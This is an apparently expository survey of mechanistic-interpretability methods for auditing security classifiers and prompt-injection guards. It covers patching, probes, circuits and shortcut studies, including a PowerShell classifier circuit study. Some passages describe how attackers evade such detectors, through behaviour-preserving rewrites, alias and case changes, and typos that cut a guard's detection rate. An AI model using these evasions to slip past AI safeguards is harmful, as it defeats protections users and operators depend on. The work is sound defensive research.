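# Mechanistic Interpretability in Pre-Release Audits of Security Classifiers

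## Security classifiers, release audits and the tools for looking inside a model

A security classifier is a model that labels an input as malicious or benign, or as unsafe or safe, so that a larger system can block it, flag it or let it through. Antivirus products, email gateways, code-review tools and chat assistants all use security classifiers, and many of the newer ones are neural networks. Developers choose a network's architecture and labelled examples, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside it, so nobody writes down the rule it uses to tell bad from good. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover that rule by examining and altering the network's internal computation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as knowing enough about its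 mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. In a pre-release audit, that goal is to make a sound decision about whether to release the classifier.

### From input to action

Security classifiers take different kinds of input. A malicious-script classifier reads the text of a program, for instance one in PowerShell, the command language of Windows administrators, and tries to separate attackers' scripts from administrators' scripts. This is difficult because, as Fetterman (2026) points out in *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, commands that download files or decode hidden strings appear in both. Other classifiers do the same job for executable files and documents. A vulnerability detector checks source code for flaws that an attacker could exploit, so the programmer who wrote an "unsafe" input may have meant no harm. A guard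 screens the prompts or outputs of a language model. Some guards look for harmful content, others for prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or document to hijack the model that processes it. A fake-speech detector estimates whether the speech in a recording came from a person or a synthesiser.

Each of these is one stage in a pipeline. Preprocessing software first unpacks an archive, decodes a file, cuts a long script down to a maximum length or slices a recording into frames. The model then turns the result into a score. For a two-label classifier, the natural score is the decision margin, which is the model's score for "malicious" minus its score for "benign". A threshold converts the margin into a label, and a policy converts the label into an action, such as deleting the file or alerting an analyst. If the harmful commands are at the end of a script and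 preprocessing cuts them off, the classifier will label the script benign, and studying the network's internals will not reveal the cause.

The classifier can miss a malicious input by labeling it benign, or raise a false alarm by labeling a benign input malicious. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and the trade-off is harder because attacks are rare. In an invented example, a company runs 100,000 scripts a day, of which 50 are malicious. Its classifier catches 96% of the malicious scripts and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. It therefore catches 48 attacks and misses two, but it also raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alert in 22 is real. The people who handle the alerts will want a higher threshold, which would cause more misses.

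Held-out accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on examples that developers kept out of training but drew from the same sources. In ordinary classification it is a fair forecast of performance after release, because the examples that arrive later resemble those in the test set. It is a less reliable forecast for a security classifier, because an attacker can study the classifier, choose the input, try again after each failure and reuse whatever works. The attacker's easiest method is the behaviour-preserving rewrite, which changes the surface of an input but not what it does. Fetterman lists several classes of these rewrites for PowerShell, including alias substitution, case change and the assembly of a command from fragments at run time.

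Let $m(x)$ be the margin on input $x$ and $\tau$ the threshold. A held-out test estimates how often $m(x) > \tau$ for malicious inputs drawn from some distribution $D$. An attacker looks for any $x'$ in $R(x)$, the set of rewrites that preserve what $x$ does, for which $m(x') < \tau$. A classifier can do very well on the test and badly against the attacker, usually because it relies on a shortcut, which is a feature, such as the spelling of a command, that predicts the label in the available data but isn't what makes an input malicious.

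### What a release audit decides

A pre-release audit checks whether the evidence supports the developer's claims about a classifier at a given threshold and for a given use. It leads to a decision to release, release with conditions or hold back. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. The access it calls for includes model internals. The paper focuses on the most capable general-purpose systems, and on whole companies rather than single filters, but its definition applies reasonably well to a malware classifier.

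A benchmark run is much narrower than an audit and measures only a classifier's score on a fixed set of examples. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that two models with the same score may reach it by quite different computations, one robust and the other a shortcut. In red-teaming, people or programs search for inputs on which the classifier fails. Each such input proves that a fault exists, but finding none proves less, since the value of that result depends on how hard and how cleverly the team looked. An audit can draw on both benchmarks and red-teaming, but neither is an audit by itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a developer whose safety framework promised external red-teaming but did not promise that third parties would conduct or audit its evaluations.

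Brundage and colleagues add two cautions that apply whether or not any law requires the audit. The first is against what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor examines one component in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole system. The script that preprocessing cut short is an example. The second is that findings should be reported with the assumptions they rest on and should lapse when those assumptions fail. For a classifier, findings would lapse after retraining, a new threshold or a change in preprocessing.

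Internal examination is attractive here because behavioural tests can confirm a fault but cannot rule one out. Barez and colleagues list claims that must hold beyond the tested inputs as one kind that needs mechanistic analysis. They also acknowledge that the analysis takes a lot of computing and researchers' time, and that its explanations are often incomplete.

### The parts of a transformer

This research is mainly about transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or symbols, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This matters for security because the same command can split into different tokens depending on its capitalization. PowerShell treats ordinary and alternating capitals as identical, but the network may start from different numbers.

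The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads and an MLP block (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). An attention head moves information between positions. For each token, it computes weights over the tokens before it and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the current position. An MLP block transforms the vector at each position separately. Researchers label heads by layer and number, so L12H15 is head 15 in layer 12.

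Heads and MLP blocks do not pass their results along a chain, each replacing the last. They all add to a shared running total, the residual stream. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, then, leaving aside some rescaling,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the layer's attention heads have added their part. Applying the equation over and over shows that the final vector is the input vector plus everything that every component has added on the way. A last matrix multiplication turns this final vector into logits, one raw score for each possible output. In a classifier built from a language model, the outputs that count are the two label words, and the decision margin is the difference between their logits. Each component therefore shifts the margin directly, through what it adds to the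 total, and also indirectly, by changing the input of every later component.

A component's activations are the numbers it produces on a given input. Inside the model, an auditor can only read activations or change them.

### Ablation and patching, with an example

Ablation is the bluntest test of whether a model's behaviour depends on a component. The analyst replaces the component's output with zeros, or with its average over a dataset, and checks whether the behaviour survives. The analyst can also ablate part of the input, for example by deleting a command name from a script and checking whether the margin falls. An output of all zeros may never occur in normal operation, so the rest of the network may receive values unlike any in training. According to the documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score the answers of other models, zero ablation puts the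 network out of distribution by construction. A drop in the score may therefore come from this disturbance rather than from the loss of the component.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it produced on a different input, which is more delicate than replacing it with zeros. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a practical guide to the method, recommends using two inputs that differ in one key respect, so that the experiment controls for everything else.

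In an invented example, a classifier gives a margin of +4 to a malicious script that downloads a file and runs it, and −3 to a matched benign script that only stores the file. The analyst runs the benign script and saves the activation of one attention head, then runs the malicious script, replaces that head's activation with the saved one and lets the rest of the computation proceed as usual. The margin falls from +4 to +1, which is 3 of the 7 points separating the two scripts. A second experiment does the reverse, inserting the head's activation from the malicious run into the benign run.

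| Run | Margin | Probability of "malicious" | Label at threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious script, untouched | +4 | 0.98 | malicious |
| Benign script, untouched | −3 | 0.05 | benign |
| Malicious script, head patched from the benign run | +1 | 0.73 | malicious |
| Benign script, head patched from the malicious run | −2.5 | 0.08 | benign |

In the first experiment, the head accounts for 3 of the 7 points. Barez and colleagues give the general formula for averages over many pairs. It divides the change caused by the patch by the change that a complete swap of inputs would have caused, which here gives $(1-4)/(-3-4) = 3/7$, or about 43%. A value near 1 would mean that the head carried the whole difference, and a value near 0 that it carried almost none. The separate effects of the other components need not add up to the remaining 4 points, because components interact.

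The 43% also depends on how the effect is measured. The same patch removes 75% of the malicious score if the denominator is the starting margin of 4, but it closes only 27% of the gap in probabilities (a margin $m$ corresponds to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-m})$). A count of flipped labels would show no effect, because the label did not change. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the choice between logits and probabilities can reverse the ranking of components. Auditors would therefore benefit from asking for the raw margins.

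### Necessity and sufficiency

The first patch in the example tested how necessary the head is, meaning how much the behaviour weakens without it. Removing the head's contribution on a malicious script lowered the margin by 3. The second patch tested how sufficient the head is, meaning how far supplying its contribution brings the behaviour about. The margin barely moved, from −3 to −2.5. Heimersheim and Nanda call these two directions noising and denoising, respectively, and stress that they are not symmetric.

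Their illustration uses logic gates. Suppose that our head responds to the download, a second head responds to the execution of what was downloaded, and a later MLP block acts as an AND gate, raising the score only when both signals are present. Spoiling either signal in the malicious run lowers the margin, so both heads show up as necessary. Supplying only one signal to the benign run has almost no effect, because the other is still missing. If the block is instead an OR gate, either signal is enough. Supplying one to the benign run then raises the score, but spoiling one in the malicious run has no effect, because the other is still there. An analyst who ran only the spoiling test would wrongly dismiss both heads.

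Real models contain something like an OR gate. Researchers have found backup heads, which have little effect until a main head fails and then replace part of its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backups restored about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, ablating a head that contributes 3 points would cause a drop of only 0.9 points. A small drop under ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant.

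Tests of sufficiency can also mislead when they target a late component. Its activation already reflects the earlier steps, so copying it from a malicious run carries over their results too. Even if that copy alone makes the classifier label the benign script malicious, the earlier steps may still have been indispensable.

The choice of pair limits both tests. Patching picks out components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. If both scripts contain the same download command, a head that only recognises the command will behave the same way in both runs, and patching it will change nothing, even if the classifier relies on it heavily. Fetterman matched his benign and malicious scripts on suspicious commands so that the mere presence of a command could not explain the difference in labels. This design requires another test, such as deleting the command from the input, to measure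 how much the command itself counts. Heimersheim and Nanda make the broader point that patching results describe the model's behaviour only on the inputs used in the experiment.

### Circuits

A single head rarely produces a behaviour alone. A network can be drawn as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a part of that graph claimed to be responsible for a given behaviour. Analysts look for circuits with path patching, which replaces the signal along one connection and leaves the component's other connections unchanged. Because large models have so many connections, automated methods are used for the search. ACDC works backwards from the output and discards each connection whose removal changes the score by less than a set amount. Edge attribution patching estimates the importance of all connections at once, using two runs of the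 model and one pass of gradients, but is less accurate.

Circuits can also be necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. Disabling a necessary circuit degrades the behaviour. If a circuit is sufficient, the behaviour persists when everything outside the circuit is replaced with activations from a reference input. Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit reproduces what the full model does when the rest of the model is disabled in this way. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. The other 20–40% is a concern in a security setting because attackers will look for edge cases, which they suggest may be handled by components outside the circuit. Circuit discovery can also produce different circuits for the same model under different settings.

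### Information that is present and information that the model uses

Two other tools read activations without changing them. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a script contains an encoded string. A linear probe computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$ from an activation $h$, where $W$ and $b$ are learned in training and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. If the probe predicts well, the property is decodable at that point in the network. Because a flexible probe can memorise, the standard control is to train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the first.

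An analyst can only train a probe for a property they have already thought of. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find properties without specifying them first. Individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, possibly because networks represent more concepts in an activation than it has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to reconstruct each activation from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is called a feature, and an analyst can try to name it by inspecting the inputs that activate it. However, Lan and colleagues note that a feature that seems to represent a concept may not activate on every instance of it. An analyst who trusted the name "encoded payload" could therefore miss some payloads, which would be a serious gap.

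What neither tool shows is whether the model uses what it contains. Return to the invented classifier, and suppose that a probe on a late layer detects encoded strings with 99% accuracy. The analyst finds the direction in the activation that the probe relies on, removes it, and reruns the malicious script. The margin stays at +4. The information was present and, as far as this test goes, idle. (The model might hold a second copy elsewhere, so even this result is not final.)

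In real networks, how accurately a probe can read information from a representation doesn't reliably show whether the network uses that information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, but patching those parts no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count, yet patching flipped the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar result in a language model. It ranked the same sparse-autoencoder features by how heavily a probe relied on them and by how strongly the model's true-or-false margin responded to them. Many of the features the probe relied on heavily appeared to carry information without driving the model's behaviour.

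*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) measures this distinction. The analyst shifts the value that a probe's direction supposedly represents by a known amount, then compares the model's new output with the output that a real change of that size should produce. The intervention loss is the average squared difference between the two. A direction that predicts very well but has almost no influence on the output is causally inert.

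None of this matters if the probe itself is used as the detector, because then it only has to work. Barez and colleagues describe a probe that detected the triggered behaviour of a deliberately sabotaged language model with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that it ranked a triggered input above an untriggered one more than 99 times in 100. But an intervention is needed to support an audit's claim that a classifier detects malicious scripts by what they do rather than how they are spelled, because that claim is about what the model uses.

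*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) observes that running probes over every layer takes much less compute than running interventions over every layer, so it makes sense to use probes to choose where to intervene. This does not always work. In one of the image-and-language models in that study, a probe at the key layer read the target information well, but removing the corresponding direction, or even a larger set of directions around it, had no selective effect on the behaviour. The information was too entangled with the model's general abilities for the analysts to remove it on its own.

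## What held-out test scores fail to show

Guard developers usually pool many public datasets, shuffle them and set a portion aside for testing. Each test prompt therefore comes from a dataset that also supplied training examples, often with the same formatting and style of attack. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much of a good score depends on this overlap.

### Holding out a whole dataset

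Fomin collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training), attempts to extract a secret password, and indirect injections hidden in emails, code or tool outputs. The benign prompts come from sources such as the Enron corpus of office emails. The classifier is itself a linear probe. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, processes the prompt, and a logistic regression computes a score from the residual stream after the last layer, at the last token of the user's message.

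The same kind of probe then scored an AUC (another name for AUROC) of 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation and 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out evaluation. Five-fold cross-validation tests the probe on each fifth of the pooled prompts in turn. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation tests it on each dataset in turn, after training it only on the other datasets. The probe therefore ranked about 4 in every 1,000 malicious–benign pairs in the wrong order on the first test and about 88 on the second.

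The loss was very uneven. Six of the datasets have official test splits, which allow a comparison of accuracy (in per cent) for each source, although the two columns use different samples from it:

| Dataset | Content | Other examples from it in training | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | half malicious | 94.5 | 69.1 |
| Mosscap | all malicious | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| Qualifire | 40% malicious | 95.8 | 77.8 |
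| Enron | all benign | 99.2 | 82.6 |
| Deepset | 37% malicious | 80.2 | 77.7 |
| SafeGuard | 30% malicious | 97.9 | 96.7 |

The Enron row shows that a probe trained without Enron emails raised a false alarm on about 17% of ordinary office emails. The two other datasets that contain emails consist almost entirely of attacks, so the probe may have learned to treat any email as a sign of an attack.

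Fomin repeated the comparison on three more language models and found gaps in AUC of 8.0 to 16.5 points, although every model scored above 0.99 in cross-validation. The failures also differed by model. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in a held-out dataset of injections through tool outputs, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B, a smaller model from another developer, caught none. An auditor therefore can't assume that a strength or weakness found in one guard will carry over to a similar guard built on a different model.

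### How the source reveals the label

Most of the datasets contain only one class. If every Enron email in the pool is benign, a classifier can label these emails correctly by recognising their style, without checking for an attack. Fomin tested how easy this recognition is by training a second classifier to identify each prompt's dataset. It was right 96.6% of the time from sparse-autoencoder features and 89.1% of the time from raw activations, compared with about 5.6% for guessing. These results show that the source can be decoded, but they don't show whether the detector uses it.

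Single-class datasets do not fully explain the gap either. Fomin also compared the two tests on five datasets that contain both malicious and benign prompts in reasonable proportions, and found a gap of 12.5 points. The attacks in a mixed dataset can still share a format that the benign prompts lack, and that format may not appear in other datasets.

To find features whose usefulness depends on particular datasets, Fomin trained a probe on sparse-autoencoder features and retrained it with each dataset left out. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in the full probe and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight without dataset $i$, the retention of the feature is

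$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 in the full probe to 0.1 when one dataset is removed, its retention is at most 0.05, so nearly all of its weight depended on that dataset. Fomin classed a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts. The percentage ranges from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7, so an audit file that quotes it should also give the rule.

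Eight of the 14 features barely separated malicious from benign prompts, so a simple check would have raised suspicion about them. The other six fired much more often on malicious prompts and looked like good attack detectors, but one of these six kept only 3% of its weight after the Jayavibhav dataset was removed.

When Fomin removed all 14 shortcut features, the average AUC on held-out mixed datasets moved only from 0.867 to 0.866, because other features made up for them. The ablation therefore does not support the conclusion that these shortcuts caused the fall in AUC, and Fomin does not claim that they did. Retention measures how stable a weight is when the training data change, and a feature can have an unstable weight without doing much harm.

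The attempted repairs were no more successful. In one, Fomin found the 16 directions in the activations that best predicted the dataset and removed them before training the detector. Accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points overall, though it should have risen if those directions had carried only information about the source. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. The changes were much larger on some individual datasets, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on a dataset of injections in emails and falling by 34.4 points on the tool-output injections. Some of the directions that identify a dataset appear to help identify attacks too, so deleting them removes useful information along with the shortcut. Fomin tried seven repairs in all, including reweighting the datasets and training against a dataset classifier, and the best improved accuracy by 0.7 points.

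Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation is good evidence that an ordinary test score is too high, but much weaker evidence about why. Its result also depends on which datasets the auditor has. If two of them were built the same way, holding out one still leaves much of its style in the training data. None of the held-out data comes from an attacker who has studied this particular classifier, and Fomin warns that a small gap between the ordinary and held-out scores does not prove robustness against such an attacker.

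### Detection rates and false alarms

Fomin also ran existing guards on the same prompts. Prompt Guard 2, Meta's small detector of injections and jailbreaks, caught 37.3% of the indirect injections in emails, code and tables. Llama Guard 3, a larger Meta model trained mainly to recognise harmful content, caught 27.4%. Llama-3.1-8B itself, when simply asked whether a prompt was safe, caught 7.1%. Those detection rates come with different false-alarm rates, so the fair comparison adjusts the threshold of Fomin's probe to match each competitor:

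| Detector | False alarms on benign prompts | Indirect injections caught | Caught by Fomin's probe at the same false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 37.3% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 27.4% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 4.4% | 7.1% | 64.9% |

The probe performs much better than two of the detectors and much worse than the third. At its default threshold, it catches 66.7% of indirect injections but also flags 6.8% of benign prompts. Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor. Zenity Labs' own account of the research, *Looking Inside*, acknowledges that this false-positive rate is too high for the probe to be used on its own.

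Low detection rates like these show that the guards miss attacks, but not that they rely on shortcuts, since a guard can also fail because its developers trained it for another purpose. The judge's result is especially sensitive to the wording of its instructions. When Fomin tried four wordings on a smaller set of prompts, the share of indirect injections the judge caught ranged from 11% to 93%, and false alarms rose from 1.4% to 18.9% between those two wordings. An audit that reports the judge's result without its instructions therefore omits information needed to interpret it.

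AUC measures ranking over all possible thresholds, but a released classifier has to work at the one its developers chose. The best threshold for Fomin's probe varied from 0.01 on some held-out datasets to 0.73 on another, and developers can't know in advance which of these datasets future traffic will resemble.

One possible remedy is to let the classifier decide only when it is confident and pass the rest to a reviewer. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) tested this on 47,611 held-out examples with several prompt-injection detectors, including a model trained specifically to give reliable probabilities. No arrangement reached a 1% miss rate without passing more than 91.8% of the inputs to the reviewer. The detector then decided fewer than 4,000 examples itself and still raised a substantial number of false alarms. These results come from one test set, and an operator would have to choose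 the confidence threshold before seeing the labels. Even so, they suggest that confidence is a poor substitute for the ability to tell attacks from ordinary prompts.

### Position, trigger words and topic

A more direct way to look for a shortcut is to vary one surface feature of a benign input and see whether the system rejects it. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this for three features. Most of the systems it tests are language models (Llama 3 and Mistral) fine-tuned with StruQ or SecAlign to resist injected instructions, rather than security classifiers. Its test of trigger words also covers five stand-alone guards.

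For the position test, Li and colleagues put two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt and asked the model to answer both. They counted any response from which they could not extract a valid answer as a refusal, including garbled and missing answers. On multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, Mistral with SecAlign failed to answer 1.1% of the first questions and 89.6% of the second. The original Mistral failed to answer 2.7% of the first and 2.3% of the second, so the second questions were no harder.

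Llama 3 with StruQ gave similar figures, 6% and 90%, but these are harder to interpret. The Llama prompts put the second question in a separate input slot, and StruQ trains a model to prioritise instruction fields over data fields, so the model may ignore that question partly by design. The Mistral prompts kept both questions in the same slot, so they are better evidence of a position bias.

The trigger-word test used 113 benign prompts, each containing three words that are common in attacks, such as "override". Li and colleagues compared the guards' false alarms on these prompts with those on ordinary benign prompts, then removed the trigger words and ran the guards again. The figures are percentages of benign prompts that each guard labelled unsafe:

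| Guard | Ordinary benign prompts | Prompts with trigger words | Same prompts, trigger words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1 | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| FMOPS | 65.3 | 86.7 | 78.7 |
| Deepset | 65.9 | 87.6 | 86.7 |

The last two columns are the ones to compare because they cover the same prompts. Removing the trigger words cut ProtectAI's false alarms by 30 points, which is strong evidence that it relies on them. Lakera Guard looks worse in the comparison between different prompts, where its false alarms rose by 49 points, but removing the words lowered them by only about 11. Most of the rise must come from something else about these prompts, perhaps their subject or phrasing. Deepset's guard changed its label on only one prompt when the words were removed. The paper's main claim, that one trigger word can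 raise false refusals by up to 50%, is therefore too strong. It rests on the comparison between different prompts, and each prompt with trigger words had three of them.

The topic test is the weakest of the three. The defended models lost accuracy on questions about science, mathematics and other subjects far from their defence training. Mistral's average accuracy, for example, fell from 23.3% to 12.1% with StruQ and 10.1% with SecAlign. But Li and colleagues did not compare these subjects with familiar ones, so a general loss of ability would produce the same result. Three of the four averages for defended models also match, to within rounding, averages calculated from the position experiment, so the two tests may not be independent.

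Even good evidence of a shortcut, such as that for ProtectAI's trigger words, doesn't show how the shortcut works. The guard might react to each word separately in an early layer, or it might combine the words into a broader representation of the prompt as being about attacking computers. The difference matters for the repair. Li and colleagues suggest training on benign examples that look like attacks, but acknowledge that the effect on attack detection is unclear. If the guard has learned a list of trigger words, this training might remove only those that appear in the new examples.

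### Deleting words and adding typos

An auditor who doesn't know which words to suspect can delete each token of an input separately and record whether the label changes. If it does, the decision depended on that token, given the rest of the input. But the token may not be a shortcut. For example, deleting the only command that runs a downloaded file may make a malicious script harmless, in which case the label should change. The auditor has to check what the shortened input does before counting the change as a fault.

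A decision that stays the same after every single-word deletion isn't necessarily sound either. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that sort users' requests into categories, describes a Portuguese request for calendar notifications. The model chose its category with a probability of 0.9999, and no single-word deletion changed the choice because the evidence was redundant, as in the OR gate example but with words instead of attention heads. A guard that relied on two shortcuts could pass a single-token test in the same way. High confidence does not identify the decisions that such tests explain well, since the correlation between the two was weak to moderate and its sign varied across models and languages.

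Li and colleagues measured false alarms, but an attacker benefits from misses. Testing for misses means applying behaviour-preserving rewrites, such as Fetterman's for PowerShell, to malicious inputs. For prompts, the change can be as small as a typo. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi added about three common typos per message and tested a prompt-injection probe that reads the activations at one position. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 1%, the share of attacks the probe caught fell by 12 percentage points. Language models handle such typos easily, so the attack still works on the model the probe is meant to protect.

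David and colleagues could also see part of the cause because they had the activations. A typo rotated the vector that the probe reads by 43 to 56 degrees at the affected token, and the disturbance fell below 15% within about ten tokens. That pattern suggested combining readings from several positions. This repair cut the loss to half a point or less when the edits were confined to one place. It only reduced the damage when typos were spread through the message, so a developer who had tested it only on edits in one place would have released it as a success.

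## A circuit study of a malicious-script classifier

David and colleagues used activations to trace how a typo affects a probe. Fetterman's 2026 study of PowerShell scripts had a more ambitious aim. He looked for the components that produce a classifier's decision, used them to explain why some behaviour-preserving rewrites defeat the classifier, and turned the explanation into a check that developers could run before release.

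The study prompted two chat models to judge whether the same scripts were malicious. Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct is Cisco's model for cybersecurity work, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is Meta's general-purpose model. Foundation-Sec was slightly more accurate on ordinary scripts, but it missed 19 of 153 rewritten malicious scripts, while Llama missed none.

### Two models with a common parent

Foundation-Sec and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both derive from Llama-3.1-8B, although Fetterman calls Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the base model of Foundation-Sec and attributes the differences between them to security fine-tuning. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco took Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions, and continued its training on about 5.1 billion tokens of security text. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct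 Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco then trained the result to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Meta produced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by applying its own instruction training to Llama-3.1-8B.

This strengthens one of Fetterman's conclusions and weakens another. If two companies separately train the same model and both versions use the same internal route, the route probably comes from the parent model. But a difference between the versions could come from Cisco's security text, Cisco's instruction training or Meta's instruction training, and Fetterman's comparison can't separate them. The security text is the most likely source of any new association between a command and an attack, because Kassianik and colleagues gave extra weight to text about attackers' methods, and Weerawardhena and colleagues tried to avoid adding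 new security knowledge during instruction training. Cisco has released the intermediate model, so an auditor could test this guess by comparing each stage with the one before it.

Cisco also did not train Foundation-Sec explicitly for PowerShell classification. Its training was for general cybersecurity knowledge, as Fetterman explains in Cisco's blog post about the study. His results therefore may not carry over to a model trained on thousands of labelled scripts. He had built such a model earlier, a small RoBERTa model trained specifically to classify PowerShell scripts. In a test he reports in *Defending at Machine Speed*, it reached 99% accuracy and caught 98% of the malicious scripts. The circuit study does not examine the RoBERTa model, although that model is closer to what a company would release as a script classifier.

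Foundation AI's model card for Foundation-Sec, *Foundation Sec 8B Instruct*, also rules out autonomous security decisions without human review. Review protects better against false alarms than against misses, because a script that the classifier labels benign will not usually reach a reviewer.

Fetterman works at Talos, Cisco's security research group, so this is a developer's study of its own model, not a third-party audit. The unflattering result suggests that he wasn't simply promoting the product, but he also devised the audit method that the study is meant to support.

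### Matching the scripts

Fetterman began with 2,556 labelled scripts, about half malicious, and capped their length at 12,000 characters. He sorted the scripts into seven families by the suspicious command or option they contained. For example, DownloadFile saves a file from the internet, Invoke-WebRequest fetches content from a web address, and Invoke-Expression runs text as code. Within each family, he paired malicious scripts with benign scripts of similar length.

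This produced 380 candidate pairs. Fetterman kept only the 293 in which the classifier had labelled both scripts correctly. The filter makes patching results easier to read, because each experiment starts from correct decisions on both scripts. It also removes every script that the classifier got wrong. The resulting circuit therefore shows how the model succeeds, and an auditor who wants to know why it fails on unmodified scripts would need to study some of the discarded pairs.

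The 293 pairs contain only 456 different scripts instead of 586, because some scripts appear several times. The pairs therefore carry less information than 293 independent pairs would. About half of the pairs (146) belong to the DownloadFile family, and 19 belong to Invoke-WebRequest, the family on which the audit method's success depends.

### The route through Layer 12

The circuit search began with a small set of pairs and pointed to L0H11, an attention head in the first layer, as an early detector. The strongest later effects came from a group of heads in Layer 12, especially L12H15, L12H5, L12H4 and L12H28. Fetterman calls this a late-attention route, but it is late only relative to the detector, since 19 of the model's 32 layers come after Layer 12.

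He grades his claims on what he calls a claim ladder. The early detector, L0H11, is a discovery, which motivates further tests but isn't final evidence by itself. Two claims are validations because he tested them on all 293 pairs. One is that a minimal route runs from L0H11 to L12H15, L12H5 and L12H4, and the other is that the four Layer 12 heads together form a stronger bundle. A refinement treats another head, L12H2, as a helper that matters for some families. The next rungs are the comparison with Llama and then the explanation of the misses. This grading lets an auditor see at once that the claim about L0H11 as a detector has less support than the claim about the Layer 12 bundle.

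Patching the four-head bundle reduced the average margin on malicious scripts from 4.71 to about 0.89. Yet the label changed in only 87 of the 293 pairs, or 30%. The results by family show how differently the two measures can behave:

| Family | Pairs | Average change in margin | Labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DownloadFile | 146 | −5.05 | 16% |
| DownloadString | 43 | −4.12 | 51% |
| FromBase64String | 35 | −1.29 | 34% |
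| Invoke-Expression, short alias | 25 | −3.48 | 44% |
| Invoke-WebRequest | 19 | −1.86 | 47% |
| Invoke-Expression | 18 | −1.66 | 56% |
| Encoded commands | 7 | −1.27 | 0% |

DownloadFile has the largest change in margin and, apart from the seven encoded-command pairs, the smallest share of flipped labels. Its malicious scripts presumably start with large margins, so even a drop of 5 points leaves most of them on the malicious side. In the Invoke-Expression family, an average drop of only 1.66 flips more than half of the labels, which suggests that many of those scripts started close to the threshold. Without DownloadFile, the overall average drop is about 2.6 points instead of 3.8.

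The margin is better than the label for finding components that contribute, but worse for checking whether a circuit explains the decision. Heimersheim and Nanda make this distinction between exploring and confirming, and note that accuracy is in some sense what we ultimately care about. By that standard, the evidence supports only a limited claim about the Layer 12 heads. They carry a large part of the difference between malicious and benign scripts, but the rest of the network keeps the original label without them in about 70% of the pairs.

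The route's share of the gap between the two classes is smaller than 81%. Dividing 3.82 by 4.71 gives 81%, but the matched benign scripts have negative margins, so the full gap is larger than 4.71.

### Two inconsistencies in the patching results

Fetterman copies benign activations into a malicious run and reports a fall in the malicious margin. This patching tests necessity, but he treats it as a test of sufficiency and calls the main heads a sufficiency core.

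The two can be reconciled if "sufficient" means sufficient to produce the label "benign". Copying benign activations into a malicious run also tests this, and the activations were sufficient in 30% of the pairs. But an auditor will probably take "sufficient" to mean that the route can detect malicious scripts by itself, which a falling margin doesn't show.

A logit difference can also fall towards zero because the patch simply damages the model, which Heimersheim and Nanda warn can bring its answers closer to chance. An average of 0.89 is not far from chance. An auditor could check for this by looking at the two logits separately and by patching the same number of other heads in Layer 12.

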